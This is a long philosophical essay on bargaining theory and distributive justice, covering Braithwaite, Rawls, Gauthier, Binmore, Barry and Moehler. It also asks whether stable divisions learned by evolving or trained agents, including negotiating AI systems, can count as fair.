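A better fallback or a threat can explain why one side gets more, but that does not settle whether the division is fair. The British philosopher Richard Braithwaite took up that question in a 1954 lecture. In his example, Matthew, who plays jazz trumpet, and Luke, who plays classical piano, live in adjoining flats and can hear each other. Both have the same free hour every day, according to *The Calculus of Happiness* (1955), The Spectator's review of the lecture. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, Braithwaite (1955) used bargaining theory to work out how they should share the evenings, and his solution gives Matthew 26 evenings for every 17 that Luke gets.

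### Why the trumpeter gets more evenings

Matthew and Luke would each most like to play alone. Rawls (1999) points out in *A Theory of Justice* that Matthew would rather have both of them play at once than have silence, while Luke would rather have silence. A breakdown in which both play is therefore worse for Luke.

Braithwaite built on an arbitration scheme by Howard Raiffa, which Suppes (1958) describes in his review of *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*. Like the coco value, Raiffa's scheme starts with a zero-sum contest over the difference between the two men's payoffs. The arbitrator then picks the best agreement that keeps the resulting difference, so the winner receives evenings instead of money.

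The payoffs below are invented, but they have the features Rawls describes.

| Evening | Matthew | Luke | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matthew plays alone | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Luke plays alone | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Both play | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neither plays | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Whatever the other does, Matthew raises the difference by playing and Luke lowers it by playing. Both therefore threaten to play, which makes the difference 2. The best agreement that keeps this difference gives Matthew two evenings out of three, for average payoffs of 8 and 6. If Luke were the one who could stand the noise, he would get two evenings out of three.

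Subtracting one musician's payoff from the other's makes sense only if both payoffs are in the same unit. Braithwaite proposed a common unit by assuming that each musician gains equally when he switches from his cautious strategy to a minimax strategy while the other stays cautious. Suppes admired the attempt but noted that Braithwaite defended it almost entirely with geometry, and he doubted that the properties of a parabola would persuade the musicians to give up evenings.

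Rawls's objection would remain even if everyone accepted the unit. He changes the instruments, so that Matthew plays the drums and does not care whether Luke plays, while Luke plays violin sonatas. Braithwaite's analysis then makes it fair for Matthew to drum as often as he likes. (With the payoffs above, if Matthew gets 10 whenever he drums and 0 otherwise, the scheme gives him every evening.) Rawls thinks this shows that the analysis does not start the bargaining from a morally acceptable status quo.

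Rawls writes that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice." He notes that people adopt principles of justice to avoid settling claims by force and cunning, so trial by combat does not qualify, even though it also settles whose claim comes first. A principle of justice has to rank claims by something other than the claimants' social position or ability to intimidate.

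### Four routes to seven and three

Threats are only one source of a better bargaining position. Suppose Ann and Ben can grow ten sacks of grain if they farm together. The table gives four versions of their situation.

| Source of Ann's advantage | What happens if they don't agree | Fallbacks (Ann, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Ann harvests four sacks from a field she cleared herself. Ben could have cleared one but didn't. | 4, 0 |
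| Luck | Rain fell on Ann's field and missed Ben's, so she harvests four sacks and he harvests none. | 4, 0 |
| Past wrongdoing | Each had an ox and could grow two sacks alone. Ann stole Ben's ox, so now she can grow four and he can grow none. | 4, 0 |
| Harm | Neither can grow anything alone, but Ann will burn four sacks in Ben's barn. | 0, −4 |

Ann's fallback is four sacks better than Ben's in every version. With transferable payoffs, Ann gets half the total plus half that difference and Ben gets the rest, so the split is always 7 sacks for Ann and 3 for Ben. In the version with the fire, this assumes that Ann can commit to burning the grain and that Ben can give her grain from his barn as well as from the harvest. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions then give the same split in every version, so any difference in fairness has to come from the story in the middle column, which neither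 formula uses.

### Rawls removes more than threats

Rawls proposes that people choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows their own class, talents or aims. If Ann and Ben had to choose a rule without knowing who would hold the torch, neither would have a reason to favour its holder. The same applies to the rain and the stolen ox.

It also applies to part of Ann's advantage from work. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later statement in which Rawls lists political power, wealth and native endowment alongside threat advantage. If Ann cleared the field because she was born stronger than Ben, her strength does not entitle her to better terms.

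Rawls might still accept the split of 7 and 3, because his difference principle allows inequalities that benefit the people who have least. Suppose that with equal shares Ann would clear less land, and the joint harvest would fall from ten sacks to five. Ben would then get 2.5 sacks, less than the 3 he gets from the unequal split. The unequal split would be justified because it leaves Ben better off, not because Ann has a fallback of 4.

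Ordinary bargaining seems to count against Rawls. A union that strikes lowers the employer's fallback, and few people think that every wage won by a strike is unjust. Rawls can reply that his principles apply to a society's basic institutions, and that people may bargain hard under laws that are fair to both sides. That reply covers strikes, but it gives Ann no reason to put down the torch if she expects to do better with it. Other theorists have tried to give her one.

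### Gauthier's relative concessions

The philosopher David Gauthier wanted to derive morality from rational bargaining, so he could not simply forbid the parties to know their own strengths. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier (1986) describes a bargain in which people start from an initial position, claim as much as they can and then make concessions. A person's claim is the most they could get while the others still receive what they started with. Their relative concession is the part of that possible gain they give up:

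(claim − share received) / (claim − initial position).

Gauthier's principle of minimax relative concession selects the agreement that minimizes the largest relative concession. If Ann's advantage comes from work, she starts with 4 and claims 10, while Ben starts with 0 and claims 6.

| Split (Ann, Ben) | Ann's concession | Ben's concession |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 | 67% | 33% |
| 7, 3 | 50% | 50% |
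| 8, 2 | 33% | 67% |

The 7–3 split has the smallest maximum concession. For two parties, the principle matches the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because someone who concedes a fraction of their largest possible gain receives the rest. In the earlier example of the risk-averse pie eater, each side would concede about 38 percent, and the other agent would get 0.618 of the pie. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* (2010) makes the same point about an earlier version of the theory, in which the smallest equal relative concession is also the greatest equal relative advantage.

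In *Social Contract II*, the economist Ken Binmore (1988) denies that any such principle holds for every bargain. He argues that the outcome depends on the moves open to the parties, and that the known game leading to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has strange rules. The players bid probabilities, and whoever bids higher proposes a deal. If the other player accepts, a referee holds a lottery that delivers the deal with the probability the proposer bid, and the status quo otherwise. Binmore asks who hired the referee and why the players obey. The criticism is good if Gauthier's principle is meant to predict what rational people will do. It makes no difference to Ann and Ben, because both formulas give them a 7–3 split, so the choice of starting point matters more in their case.

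### The proviso on the starting point

Gauthier requires that, in the initial position, nobody has bettered their own situation by worsening someone else's. He calls this condition the proviso and takes it from Robert Nozick's reading of John Locke, who held that people may take land for themselves if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Gauthier rejects two other candidates for the initial position, both of which allow gains from harming other people. One is the threat point, used by John Harsanyi, where each side is ready to do its worst. The other, from the economist James Buchanan, is whatever would result if nobody cooperated.

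Applying it means comparing Ben's situation with what it would be without Ann. His barn would be safe, so the threatened fire worsens his situation and the starting point becomes 0 and 0. He would also have his ox, so undoing the theft gives both of them a fallback of 2. But her work on her own field took nothing from him.

| Source of Ann's advantage | Fallbacks under the proviso | Fair split (Ann, Ben) |
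|---|---|---|
| Work | 4, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Luck | 4, 0 | 7, 3 |
| Past wrongdoing | 2, 2 | 5, 5 |
| Harm | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

Every row uses the same bargaining rule. Lehning explains in *Right Constraints?* that the initial position has to be corrected before bargaining, because any unfairness in it carries over to the outcome. For example, equal concessions measured from a starting point of 0 and −4 still reward Ann for the fire.

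The result for luck is harder to accept. Ann gets two extra sacks because of the rain, though she did no more than Ben to bring it. *The Maximum Claims of Gauthier's Bargainers* asks in its subtitle whether the fixed social inequalities in Gauthier's theory are acceptable. A Gauthierian can answer that the rain took nothing from Ben, and that he would be bettering himself at Ann's expense if she had to share its benefits before any bargain. That answer assumes the benefits were hers to begin with, which someone like Rawls denies.

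Ben can also lose everything without anyone harming him. In *Bargaining for Justice*, Hardin (2009) calls Gauthier's theory partial because it covers only what people gain by working together, beyond what they could produce alone. If Ben falls ill and Ann can grow all ten sacks without him, there is no surplus to divide and he gets nothing. Gauthier can say that his theory sets the terms of cooperation and leaves aid to other principles. But then a complete account of fairness needs those principles too, especially for someone in Ben's position.

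### Binmore on agreements that will not hold

The proviso helps Ben only if Ann keeps to the 5–5 split. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, argues that fairness evolved to balance power, not replace it. In his view, an agreement that ignores what people can do to each other will not last unless someone can punish those who break it. His evidence includes foraging societies, where people share food on fairly equal terms but hide some when they think they can get away with it. In some of these societies, people may take food from someone they think has too much, and he cannot stop them if the rest of the group agrees.

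This argument does not require 7 and 3 whenever Ann has the power to get it, because even if she can harvest four sacks alone, 5 and 5 is still one of the many splits that both of them prefer to no agreement. According to Binmore (2006), people use fairness norms to choose among such splits. He describes the norms as devices for selecting one of the many efficient equilibria of the repeated game that our ancestors played. He thinks that people choose roughly as they would behind Rawls's veil, which requires them to compare one person's gains with another's. The Nash solution involves no such comparison, and Binmore says that it has no ethical merit and is useful only for predicting what self-interested people will do.

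His insistence on enforcement also weakens some threats. In *Social Contract II* he notes that announcing a commitment is not the same as making one. As with the row agent's attack in the trading game, Ann has no reason to burn the barn once the negotiation has failed, so Ben can hold out for 5 unless she can bind herself. But she profits from stealing the ox whether or not she and Ben ever agree, so a baseline based only on what self-interested people would do leaves her with it. Grillo (2026) uses a baseline of this kind, measuring equal gains from the point that self-interested play would reach. That baseline would exclude the empty threat to burn the barn but include the proceeds of a profitable theft.

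The obvious objection is that an arrangement can last for centuries and be unjust throughout. If Ann's family has a militia and Ben's does not, the terms between them may last a long time. Binmore replies that there is no further standard to appeal to. He says that if our ancestors had come to share in some other way, those norms would now seem just as solid to us. This may explain why people feel sure about fairness, but it doesn't tell Ben whether he should accept the terms.

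Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, argues that Binmore's own assumptions make it hard to explain why a sense of justice evolved. Because Binmore assumes that people care only about themselves, he has to claim that foragers watched each other closely enough to enforce cooperation. But in a group with such reliable monitoring, a sense of justice would have brought no advantage. Binmore's point about many equilibria is a partial answer. Even people who are certain to be caught have to know which of many possible arrangements the others will enforce, and a shared sense of fairness could help them work this out without a fight. This answer doesn't explain why people care about fairness when nobody is watching.

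### Barry's two kinds of justice

Barry, in *Theories of Justice* (1989), starts from Braithwaite's musicians and uses them to separate two ideas of justice, usually called justice as mutual advantage and justice as impartiality. In the first, justice consists of limits on self-interest that everyone gains by accepting, while in the second it consists of what people would accept from an impartial standpoint.

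The 7–3 split under threat of fire passes the test of mutual advantage because Ben gets 3 instead of losing 4, and Ann gets 7 instead of nothing. Barry thinks theories based on mutual advantage go wrong here, because almost any deal benefits someone whose alternative is bad enough. In *Brian Barry and justice beyond blackmail*, the economist Vittorio Pelligra summarises Barry's view that a theory that takes unequal starting points as given can describe how bargains turn out but cannot establish how they should.

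Pelligra adds the case of a poor tenant who rents a damp, dilapidated flat because the alternative is the street. Barry's and Gauthier's tests differ more sharply here than in the burning barn case. The landlord did nothing to make the tenant poor, and the tenant would be no better housed if the landlord did not exist, so the rent does not violate Gauthier's proviso. Barry's test is whether the tenant could reasonably reject the principle behind the deal if both had equal moral standing. A principle that lets landlords charge as much as desperate tenants will pay seems easy to reject.

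Under this test, Ben can reject rules that reward Ann for arson or theft. He also has a strong case against a rule that lets rainfall decide the shares, although Gauthier's proviso allows such a rule. Ann can object to a rule that gives her nothing extra for clearing a field, because she would put in all the effort and get only half the harvest. The test doesn't determine how much extra she should get, because impartiality only rules out some splits, whereas the bargaining solutions always produce a specific one.

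Barry faces a harder objection about motive. Ann may agree that Ben could reasonably reject her terms and still prefer seven sacks to five. Barry does not ask her to be an altruist, and he can point out that many people want to be able to justify their actions to the people they affect. But someone without that wish gets no reason from his theory to give up two sacks. In *Justice as Something Else*, de Jasay is suspicious of the whole project and complains that modern theorists keep redefining justice as something else, whether mutual advantage, relative concession or impartiality.

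### A floor under the Nash solution

In *The (Stabilized) Nash Bargaining Solution as a Principle of Distributive Justice*, the philosopher Michael Moehler (2010) tries to secure some protection for Ben while assuming only that Ann is self-interested. He argues that the plain Nash solution fails as a principle of justice because it conflicts with common moral intuitions and cannot keep cooperation stable when people deal with each other repeatedly. His amended version first meets each person's basic needs, then divides the rest according to bargaining power.

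Suppose Ben needs four sacks of the harvest to get through the year. If we treat that need as a floor on his share in the Nash solution, the split changes from 7 and 3 to 6 and 4 in all four versions of the story. If he needs only two sacks, the split stays at 7 and 3 in all four, including the one with the fire. The floor helps him more as threats get worse. If Ann could burn fourteen sacks instead of four, the Nash solution would give her 12 and leave Ben with −2, but with the floor he would still get 4.

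Ann accepts the floor because she wants the arrangement to last, and a man who cannot live on his share has little to lose by fighting. But this reason covers only people who are able to fight. If Ben is too ill to cause trouble, Ann can let him starve without risking the arrangement, and it is hard to see why she would feed him if she were purely self-interested. Moehler limits his claim in response to such worries. *Between Traditional and Minimal Moralities* (2019) explains that his later theory has two levels. People who share enough values follow an ordinary, richer morality, and the minimal principle is for conflicts between people who disagree deeply about morals. This limit is sensible, but the weak are most exposed in those conflicts.

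Moehler set out to show that self-interested people with no shared morals would settle on a principle that expresses autonomy, equality and impartiality. The philosophers Messina and Wiens argue that he needs more moral premises than he admits. Moehler had made much the same charge against the philosopher Edward McClennen, who built a bargaining theory on agents he called full cooperators. Moehler objected that such agents already have moral limits on their rationality.

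### Who corrects the baseline

Each of these theorists accuses another of bringing in moral assumptions without saying so, and the charge is hardest to escape for anyone who corrects the fallbacks before bargaining begins. Suppose a well on Ann's land lets her grow four sacks alone. If she dug it herself, she has not made Ben worse off, and the proviso leaves the split at 7 and 3. If she fenced off a spring that both had used, and each could have grown two sacks with it, the split is 5 and 5. But suppose she fenced it thirty years ago and has since rebuilt it twice, while Ben was born after the fence went up. The formula works with fallbacks of either 4 and 0 or 2 and 2 and cannot settle which to use, so somebody has to decide whether the spring is still partly Ben's.

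Gauthier argues that the proviso follows from what makes cooperation rational and needs no prior morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* describes his rational person as a constrained maximiser, who cooperates with other cooperators even when they would gain more by cheating. Such people also have to decide which agreements to honour. Gauthier recommends what he calls narrow compliance, which means keeping agreements only if their terms are close to fair, a disposition discussed in Koons's *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (1994). A broadly compliant person would keep any agreement that is better for them than having none.

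If Ben is known to be narrowly compliant, Ann's torch is no use to her. She gets 5 sacks without the threat and none with it, so she drops the threat. The corrected baseline would then come from Ann's own interest.

But Ann can adopt a disposition too. If she is known never to settle for less than 7, Ben can have 3 or lose 4, so he does better by accepting. As with demands in the Nash demand game, each disposition benefits the person who holds it if the other gives way. Gauthier appeals to equal rationality. Ann would not think it rational to accept such terms in Ben's place, so she should not expect him to accept them. His critics can answer that what is rational for someone depends on their actual position, and Ann is not in Ben's. Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a further problem in the definition of narrow compliance, and Koons, who is sympathetic to Gauthier, offers a repair. A repaired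 definition still needs a standard for which terms are fair, and so far only the proviso supplies one.

Rawls never needed this argument to succeed. He says that bargaining theory cannot explain justice while it takes people's circumstances and preferences as given, and he designed the original position to supply the missing status quo. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* is a recent attempt to combine the two approaches. It applies a moral rule to the Nash bargaining game before anyone bargains, so that the parties choose their disagreement points as rights and have equal bargaining power. Whether Ben owes Ann two extra sacks for her work, her luck or her torch then depends on how well someone can defend the rule, and that defence has to come from moral argument about what people may keep and what they may do to each other.

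## Whether a stable division is evidence of a fair one

Whether Ben owes Ann two extra sacks is a moral question, and theorists disagree about which fallbacks should count in answering it. The outcome of bargaining does not settle the question, though it can seem to. Suppose two self-interested agents learn by trial and error to divide ten units, and neither can gain by leaving the division they reach. Someone might conclude that the division is fair, since either agent could have left it and neither had a reason to.

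### Three readings of the claim

The boldest reading is that stability alone makes a division fair, so a division of 7 and 3 is fair if the agents settle on it and neither gains by changing its demand. A more cautious reading is that fairness consists in something else, such as reward for work, but that stable divisions tend to be fair, so stability is evidence of fairness. The most modest reading is that a fair rule has to be stable to be useful, because people will abandon a rule if they gain by breaking it.

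The modest reading is close to Binmore's view and is hard to reject. But it only rules divisions out, and which ones it rules out depends on the circumstances. Suppose Ann has stolen enough oxen to grow six sacks alone. She would rather farm alone than accept 5 and 5, so that split is not stable. It would become stable if a court made her return the oxen. The instability of 5 and 5 may therefore show that Ann and Ben need a court rather than that the rule is bad.

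An agent may also keep to a division without consenting to it. One that gets 3 in a 7–3 split stays because it would get nothing by demanding 4 while the other agent still demands 7. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) argues that members of disadvantaged groups do best by asking for little, given what everyone else demands, so their cooperation is no sign that they accept the arrangement as just. Asking people whether a division is fair may not help much either, since the employees in Project Deal gave almost the same fairness ratings whichever model had bargained for them.

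### Several stable divisions of the same ten units

Suppose both fallbacks are 0 and the agents settle on 4 and 6. Neither gains by changing its demand, so the division is stable. But 5 and 5 or 6 and 4 would also have been stable, and the agents, their needs and their contributions are the same in all three cases. If stability makes a division fair, then 4 and 6 units are both fair shares for agent 1, and agent 2 has no complaint if its share falls from 6 to 4.

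Changing the division from 6 and 4 to 4 and 6 gives agent 1 two fewer units in every round, so agent 1 has a stake in which convention the agents adopt, and it is reasonable to ask for a justification. The choice between driving on the left and driving on the right is different, because either convention will do and no driver is worse off once everyone has switched sides.

The same example counts against treating stability as evidence of fairness. An observation is evidence that a division is fair only if it is more likely when the division is fair than when it is not. In the demand game, every division of the full ten units that leaves both agents above their fallbacks is stable. The unfair divisions among these are as stable as the fair one, whichever that is, so learning that a division is stable doesn't change the odds that it is fair.

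A test of impartiality can rule out some outcomes that are stable. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) discusses a game with two stable outcomes, one paying the two agents 15 and 10 and the other 1 and 11. An impartial rule ignores who gets which payoff, so it ranks 1 and 11 level with 11 and 1. Both agents get more from 15 and 10 than from 11 and 1, so no impartial rule that ranks an outcome higher when both agents get more would choose the second outcome. But this test can't decide between 4 and 6, 5 and 5, and 6 and 4 in the ten-unit game, because none of these divisions gives both agents more than another does, even after the agents' shares are swapped.

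### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when separately trained agents have learned different stable outcomes. In the setting they describe, two companies each train a negotiating system and deploy it without first agreeing on the rules the systems should follow.

Their simplest game is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two agents want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach, they get 4 and 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Both concerts are stable outcomes, and each can be defended on a principle. Bach gives the higher total, 5 against 4, and Stravinsky gives more to whoever gets least, 2 against 1. Choosing the concert by a coin toss that both agents can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. With fallbacks of 0, this is both the Nash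 solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

In a more complex game, the agents collect coins on a grid. They can pick up one kind of coin only by moving onto it together. This always gives the highest total reward but favours one of them. Each agent can also pick up coins of its own colour by itself, and a rule that penalises inequality lets the less favoured agent sometimes do so.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents to follow a welfare function, which scores outcomes by everyone's payoffs. One function was the total reward, and the other subtracted a penalty for inequality. Each agent cooperated according to its own function and punished partners that seemed to defect. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs in the coin game and scored each pair from 0, if cooperation failed completely, to 1, if the result was the best possible according to at least one of the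 two functions.

| Agent in one position | Partner follows total reward | Partner penalises inequality | Partner accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows total reward | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Agents with the same function cooperated well. Agents with different functions scored only 0.12 in one arrangement, but 0.92 when they exchanged positions. This is probably because each agent's function favoured that agent in the first arrangement and its partner in the second. If so, cooperation fails when each side's idea of fairness happens to suit its own interests, not whenever the two sides disagree.

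Some of the failures were misunderstandings. In the coin game, an agent sometimes treated its partner's attempt to follow a different impartial rule as defection and punished it. In the concert game, the agents did not punish each other, but they also had no way to respond to the disagreement.

The last row and column of the table show results for agents with norm-adaptive policies, Stastny and colleagues' term for policies that can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each of these agents has a list of acceptable welfare functions. If its partner seems to be following another function on the list, the agent picks again from the list instead of punishing. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common.

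A norm-adaptive agent that accepts either function will end up using the one that penalises inequality if its partner accepts only that one. Each owner therefore has a reason to train their agent to insist on the function that favours them, but cooperation may fail if both do this. Even when norm-adaptive agents agree, the division may show only which of them was less flexible.

The experiments are limited because each agent knew its partner's rewards, and the researchers wrote the lists of functions and the switching procedure by hand. They also discarded concert-game runs in which agents trained to maximise the total had learned the equal outcome instead. But in another part of the study, which didn't use assigned functions, Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents on the concert game. Some pairs settled on one efficient outcome and some on another, and agents from different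 pairs then failed to coordinate. Agents from different pairs did cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The same learning method can therefore lead to different outcomes that are stable within each pair but can fail when agents from different pairs meet.

More recent work with language models supports the same conclusion. When one model played both sides in Liang and Xu's contract negotiations, the buyer's share depended heavily on which model it was. These divisions may not be payoff-stable, but agreement between copies of one model is clearly weak evidence that the terms are fair.

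### A split that moves with the fallback

Even if learning always led to a single division, the stability of that division would not show that it was fair. Suppose two agents with fallbacks of 0 divide ten units equally, and this is fair. The designer then adds a penalty of 2 for agent 2 if they fail to agree, which moves the Nash solution to 6 and 4, as in the earlier example, and the agents learn that division. Neither agent needs more than before or has contributed more, so the fair division should still be 5 and 5. The agents have moved from a stable division that was fair to a stable division that is unfair.

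The argument's first premise is that the learned division changes with the fallback. The models of LaCroix and O'Connor support this, although the fallback often changes only how likely each division is. The second premise is that the fair division doesn't change when the fallback does. Gauthier would deny this when the fallback comes from Ann's own work, but not when it comes from a threat or a theft. It's hard to imagine anyone defending a larger share on the grounds that a programmer chose a penalty.

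A reward learner cannot distinguish legitimate fallbacks from illegitimate ones. If a Q-learner gets a reward of 4 after a failed demand, it updates its estimate in the same way whether the 4 came from clearing a field or stealing an ox, because the reward is only a number. The learned division could still match the fair one when the only fallbacks are legitimate, but the designer has to ensure that they are.

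Learned norms can even depend on payoffs that affect neither the Nash nor the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?*, O'Connor describes models she built with Justin Bruner in which one group has a higher income from other sources, whatever happens in the bargaining. This income adds the same amount to all of the group's payoffs, so neither solution changes. Yet the group with the higher income was more likely to get the larger share. One possible reason is that the bargain makes a smaller proportional difference to that group's payoffs, so the group adapts more slowly, which can be an advantage.

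A fallback can also result from an earlier bargain. O'Connor describes a model from her 2019 book in which a group that gets more in one round has a better fallback in the next. One group always ended up persistently ahead. An observer who saw only the later rounds might think the division reflected a real difference in resources, without seeing that earlier divisions had produced that difference.

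### Why evolution often favours equal shares

Supporters of the evolutionary approach can point out that learning and evolution often lead to divisions people already consider fair, an argument best known from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In *Evolution and the social contract* (2007), he considers a population that plays Wagner's demand game without the option of working alone. The population can settle on equal division or on Wagner's mixture of greedy and modest agents, and equal division has an advantage because it wastes nothing.

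Equal division has a greater advantage when similar agents tend to meet. In *Bargaining with neighbors* (Alexander and Skyrms 1999), populations whose agents bargained with strangers reached equal division only some of the time, while populations whose agents bargained with their neighbours on a grid almost always reached it, and quickly. On the grid, agents that demand half form clusters. Those inside a cluster always get half, and agents at its edge see their success and copy them.

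These results could explain why equal sharing is common. They are weaker evidence that it is fair, because an equal division spreads by avoiding failed demands and leftovers. Barrett and colleagues (1999) object that many people don't think justice always requires equal shares, especially if one party has invested more or would benefit more. If Ann did most of the work, a process that reliably led to a 5–5 split would give her too little.

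Using people's intuitions to confirm that a division is fair is also a problem. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998) describe Skyrms's approach as treating widespread intuitions as facts for evolution to explain. If the same process produced both equal sharing and our feeling that it is fair, the agreement between them is not independent support for either.

Skyrms doesn't claim that a stable division is evidence of a fair one. He writes that evolutionary analysis "does not tell you what to do", calls existing social contracts less than admirable, and uses the same methods to explain spite. In one of his games, cooperating earns an agent a little extra, say 0.1, whatever its partner does, and gives the partner 2. Two cooperators then get 2.1 each, a defector gets 2 from a cooperator, and two defectors get nothing.

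If one defector joins ten cooperators and the agents are paired at random, the defector always meets a cooperator and gets 2. Each cooperator meets the defector a tenth of the time and averages 1.9. If agents copy whoever is doing better, defection spreads. Defectors stay 0.1 ahead at every stage, and everyone's payoff eventually falls from 2.1 to 0. The result isn't payoff-stable, since any agent would gain 0.1 by cooperating, but agents that copy the most successful will not discover this. A population can therefore settle on an outcome that is bad for every member.

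### What happens when positions are unequal

Skyrms's model treats all agents alike, so it can't show what evolution favours when their positions differ. In *Nash, Bargaining, and Evolution*, Bruner studied such cases and found a strong tendency towards the Nash solution. He also found that it matters whether the bargaining problem is comprehensive, meaning that agents can throw away part of a payoff, so every division below a feasible one is also feasible.

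The stability of the Nash solution would support treating stability as evidence of fairness if the solution were itself fair, but it ignores how the parties' fallbacks arose. With fallbacks of 4 and 0, for example, it divides 10 into 7 and 3 whatever the origin of those fallbacks. Evolution matches ordinary ideas of fairness most closely when the parties are in identical positions, where the fair division was never in much doubt.

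The result also depends on the model. In *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms* (Bruner 2018), agents followed general rules for dividing things, and the utilitarian rule, which maximises total utility, was more stable than its rivals in certain respects. Unlike the Nash solution, the utilitarian rule ignores fallbacks. In the earlier example of the risk-averse pie eater, raising the other agent's fallback from 0 to 0.4 leaves that agent's share at 0.75 under the utilitarian rule but increases it from 0.667 to 0.8 under the Nash solution. If evolution can favour either rule, the fact that it favours one in a particular model can't settle the argument about fallbacks.

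O'Connor argues that social groups remove the main advantage of equal division. In a single population, a norm of demanding 60 or 40 percent is wasteful because two agents who demand 60 will sometimes meet. If agents can see who belongs to which group, members of one group can always demand 60 from the other, whose members always demand 40. Their demands then add up to 100 percent, so the unequal norm is as efficient as the equal one. Skyrms himself mentions the model of Axtell and colleagues as an example.

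Differences in power make the unequal norms more likely. In her 2025 slides, *Dynamics of Inequity*, O'Connor goes further and says that inequity is the more likely outcome of cultural evolution. That depends on the model, since the two groups in Axtell and colleagues' work reached equal division more often than either unequal norm. Her claim is more plausible for real societies, where groups usually differ in power, size and information.

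O'Connor's reply also bears on the idea that a fair process is enough to make a division fair. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that a distribution is just if it came about through just acquisitions and just transfers. O'Connor points out that nobody in her models forces anyone to bargain or to change a demand, yet one group can end up with less by historical accident. A follower of Nozick could accept that result, but would then be accepting that group membership decides people's shares even though it has nothing to do with what they did.

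### Fairness as convention

The argument so far assumes that a division can be unfair even if everyone keeps to it, which conventionalists deny. The economist Robert Sugden argued in the 1980s that conventions can arise without anyone designing them and then acquire moral force. Once people expect a convention to hold, they are harmed when others break it, and they resent it. Under a 7–3 norm, for example, someone who demands 7 loses out if the other person demands 4. On this view, people's sense of what others owe them grows out of such expectations and does not rest on any further standard.

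A conventionalist can accept that 6–4 and 4–6 splits are both stable, and say that each is fair where it is the custom. A changing fallback is also compatible with this view, because different conditions may produce different customs. A conventionalist cannot condemn a settled custom as a whole, but can still criticise one custom by appealing to another. For example, they can appeal to a norm of equal treatment, which many people profess even while treating other groups unequally. Participants in laboratory demand games also almost always ask for half.

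But even this view gives little support to the claim about learning agents. Sugden's conventions become moral because people resent those who break them and care what others think. A Q-learner only has estimates of what its demands will earn. If its partner demands more, those estimates change, but the learner does not represent the change as a violation. A conventionalist who wants to call the agents' division fair would have to explain why a regularity in their behaviour counts as a convention in the moral sense.

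A moral realist thinks that some divisions are fair whatever people's customs are. A realist can treat stability as evidence of fairness only with an independent reason to expect that learning leads to fair divisions more often than unfair ones. Success in symmetric cases is not enough, because almost any process that treats the agents alike will favour neither of them on average there, whether or not it divides fairly when their positions differ.

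Stability would be better evidence of fairness if unfairness affected what agents do. People sometimes refuse low offers because they find them insulting, even when refusing costs them money. Proposers have to take this into account, so a division that lasts among people may reflect their judgments about fairness. This gives a realist some reason to treat the division as fair, provided the judgments are reliable and people can afford to act on them. Agents rewarded only for their own shares have no such judgments. If a designer adds a reward for equality, as Zhang and colleagues did, the agents may learn to divide equally, but their division then reflects what the designer considered fair.

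### Checks an experimenter can run

Experiments can identify what a learned division depends on, but they can't determine which division is fair. The most direct check is to change one agent's fallback and nothing else. This takes many runs because learning is partly random. If an agent gets the larger share in 50 percent of runs with equal fallbacks and 60 percent with a better one, an experimenter needs about 390 runs of each version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

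If the division shifts when the fallback changes, the fallback is part of the cause. That may or may not be a reason to call the division unfair, depending on what the fallback represents, so the clearest test is a change with no moral significance, such as an arbitrary penalty. If the division stays the same, it may still be unfair. The agents may have explored too little to discover the advantage the new fallback offers, or failed to use it, as most of the language models did in the house negotiations.

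A division created by a threat may persist after the threat is removed. Suppose the fallbacks are 4 and −2 because agent 1 can damage agent 2's property, and the agents have settled on 8 and 2. If the experimenter removes the ability to do damage and continues training, the fallbacks become 4 and 0, but 8 and 2 is still stable, so the agents may stay there. The experimenter should therefore also train new agents that have never faced the threat. If the new agents settle on 7 and 3 while the old ones stay at 8 and 2, the old agents are still following a norm that the threat produced.

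Swapping roles helps separate the agent's effect on the division from the role's. If each trained agent can play either role and the larger share stays with the role, the rules or the payoffs probably explain it. If the larger share moves with the agent, skill or training is the more likely explanation. Agents that learn both roles resemble the parties in Rawls's original position in that each has to live with both shares, but this alone doesn't make them prefer equality. An agent that values only its average number of units is indifferent between a 5–5 split and a 7–3 split, since both average 5. An agent whose utility is the square root of its share prefers the equal split, with an average utility of 2.24 against 2.19, because the designer chose a utility function that makes it averse to risk.

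A stronger version of this check lets agents change groups as well as roles. O'Connor reports work by Popa and colleagues in which agents could adopt the other group's marker. The unequal norms between groups disappeared because agents who were getting less switched. If a norm survives only while people can't leave the disadvantaged group, its stability depends on that barrier. But wanting to be on the other side of a norm doesn't show that the norm is unfair, since most people would also prefer the larger share when someone else has earned it.

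The last check is to give both agents the same learning rate, network, training time and ability to predict each other. If the inequality disappears, a difference in learning capacity probably caused it. But identical settings may not equalize learning capacity. In Johanson and colleagues' fruit market, the agents that accepted offers may have learned faster just because they had fewer actions to choose from.

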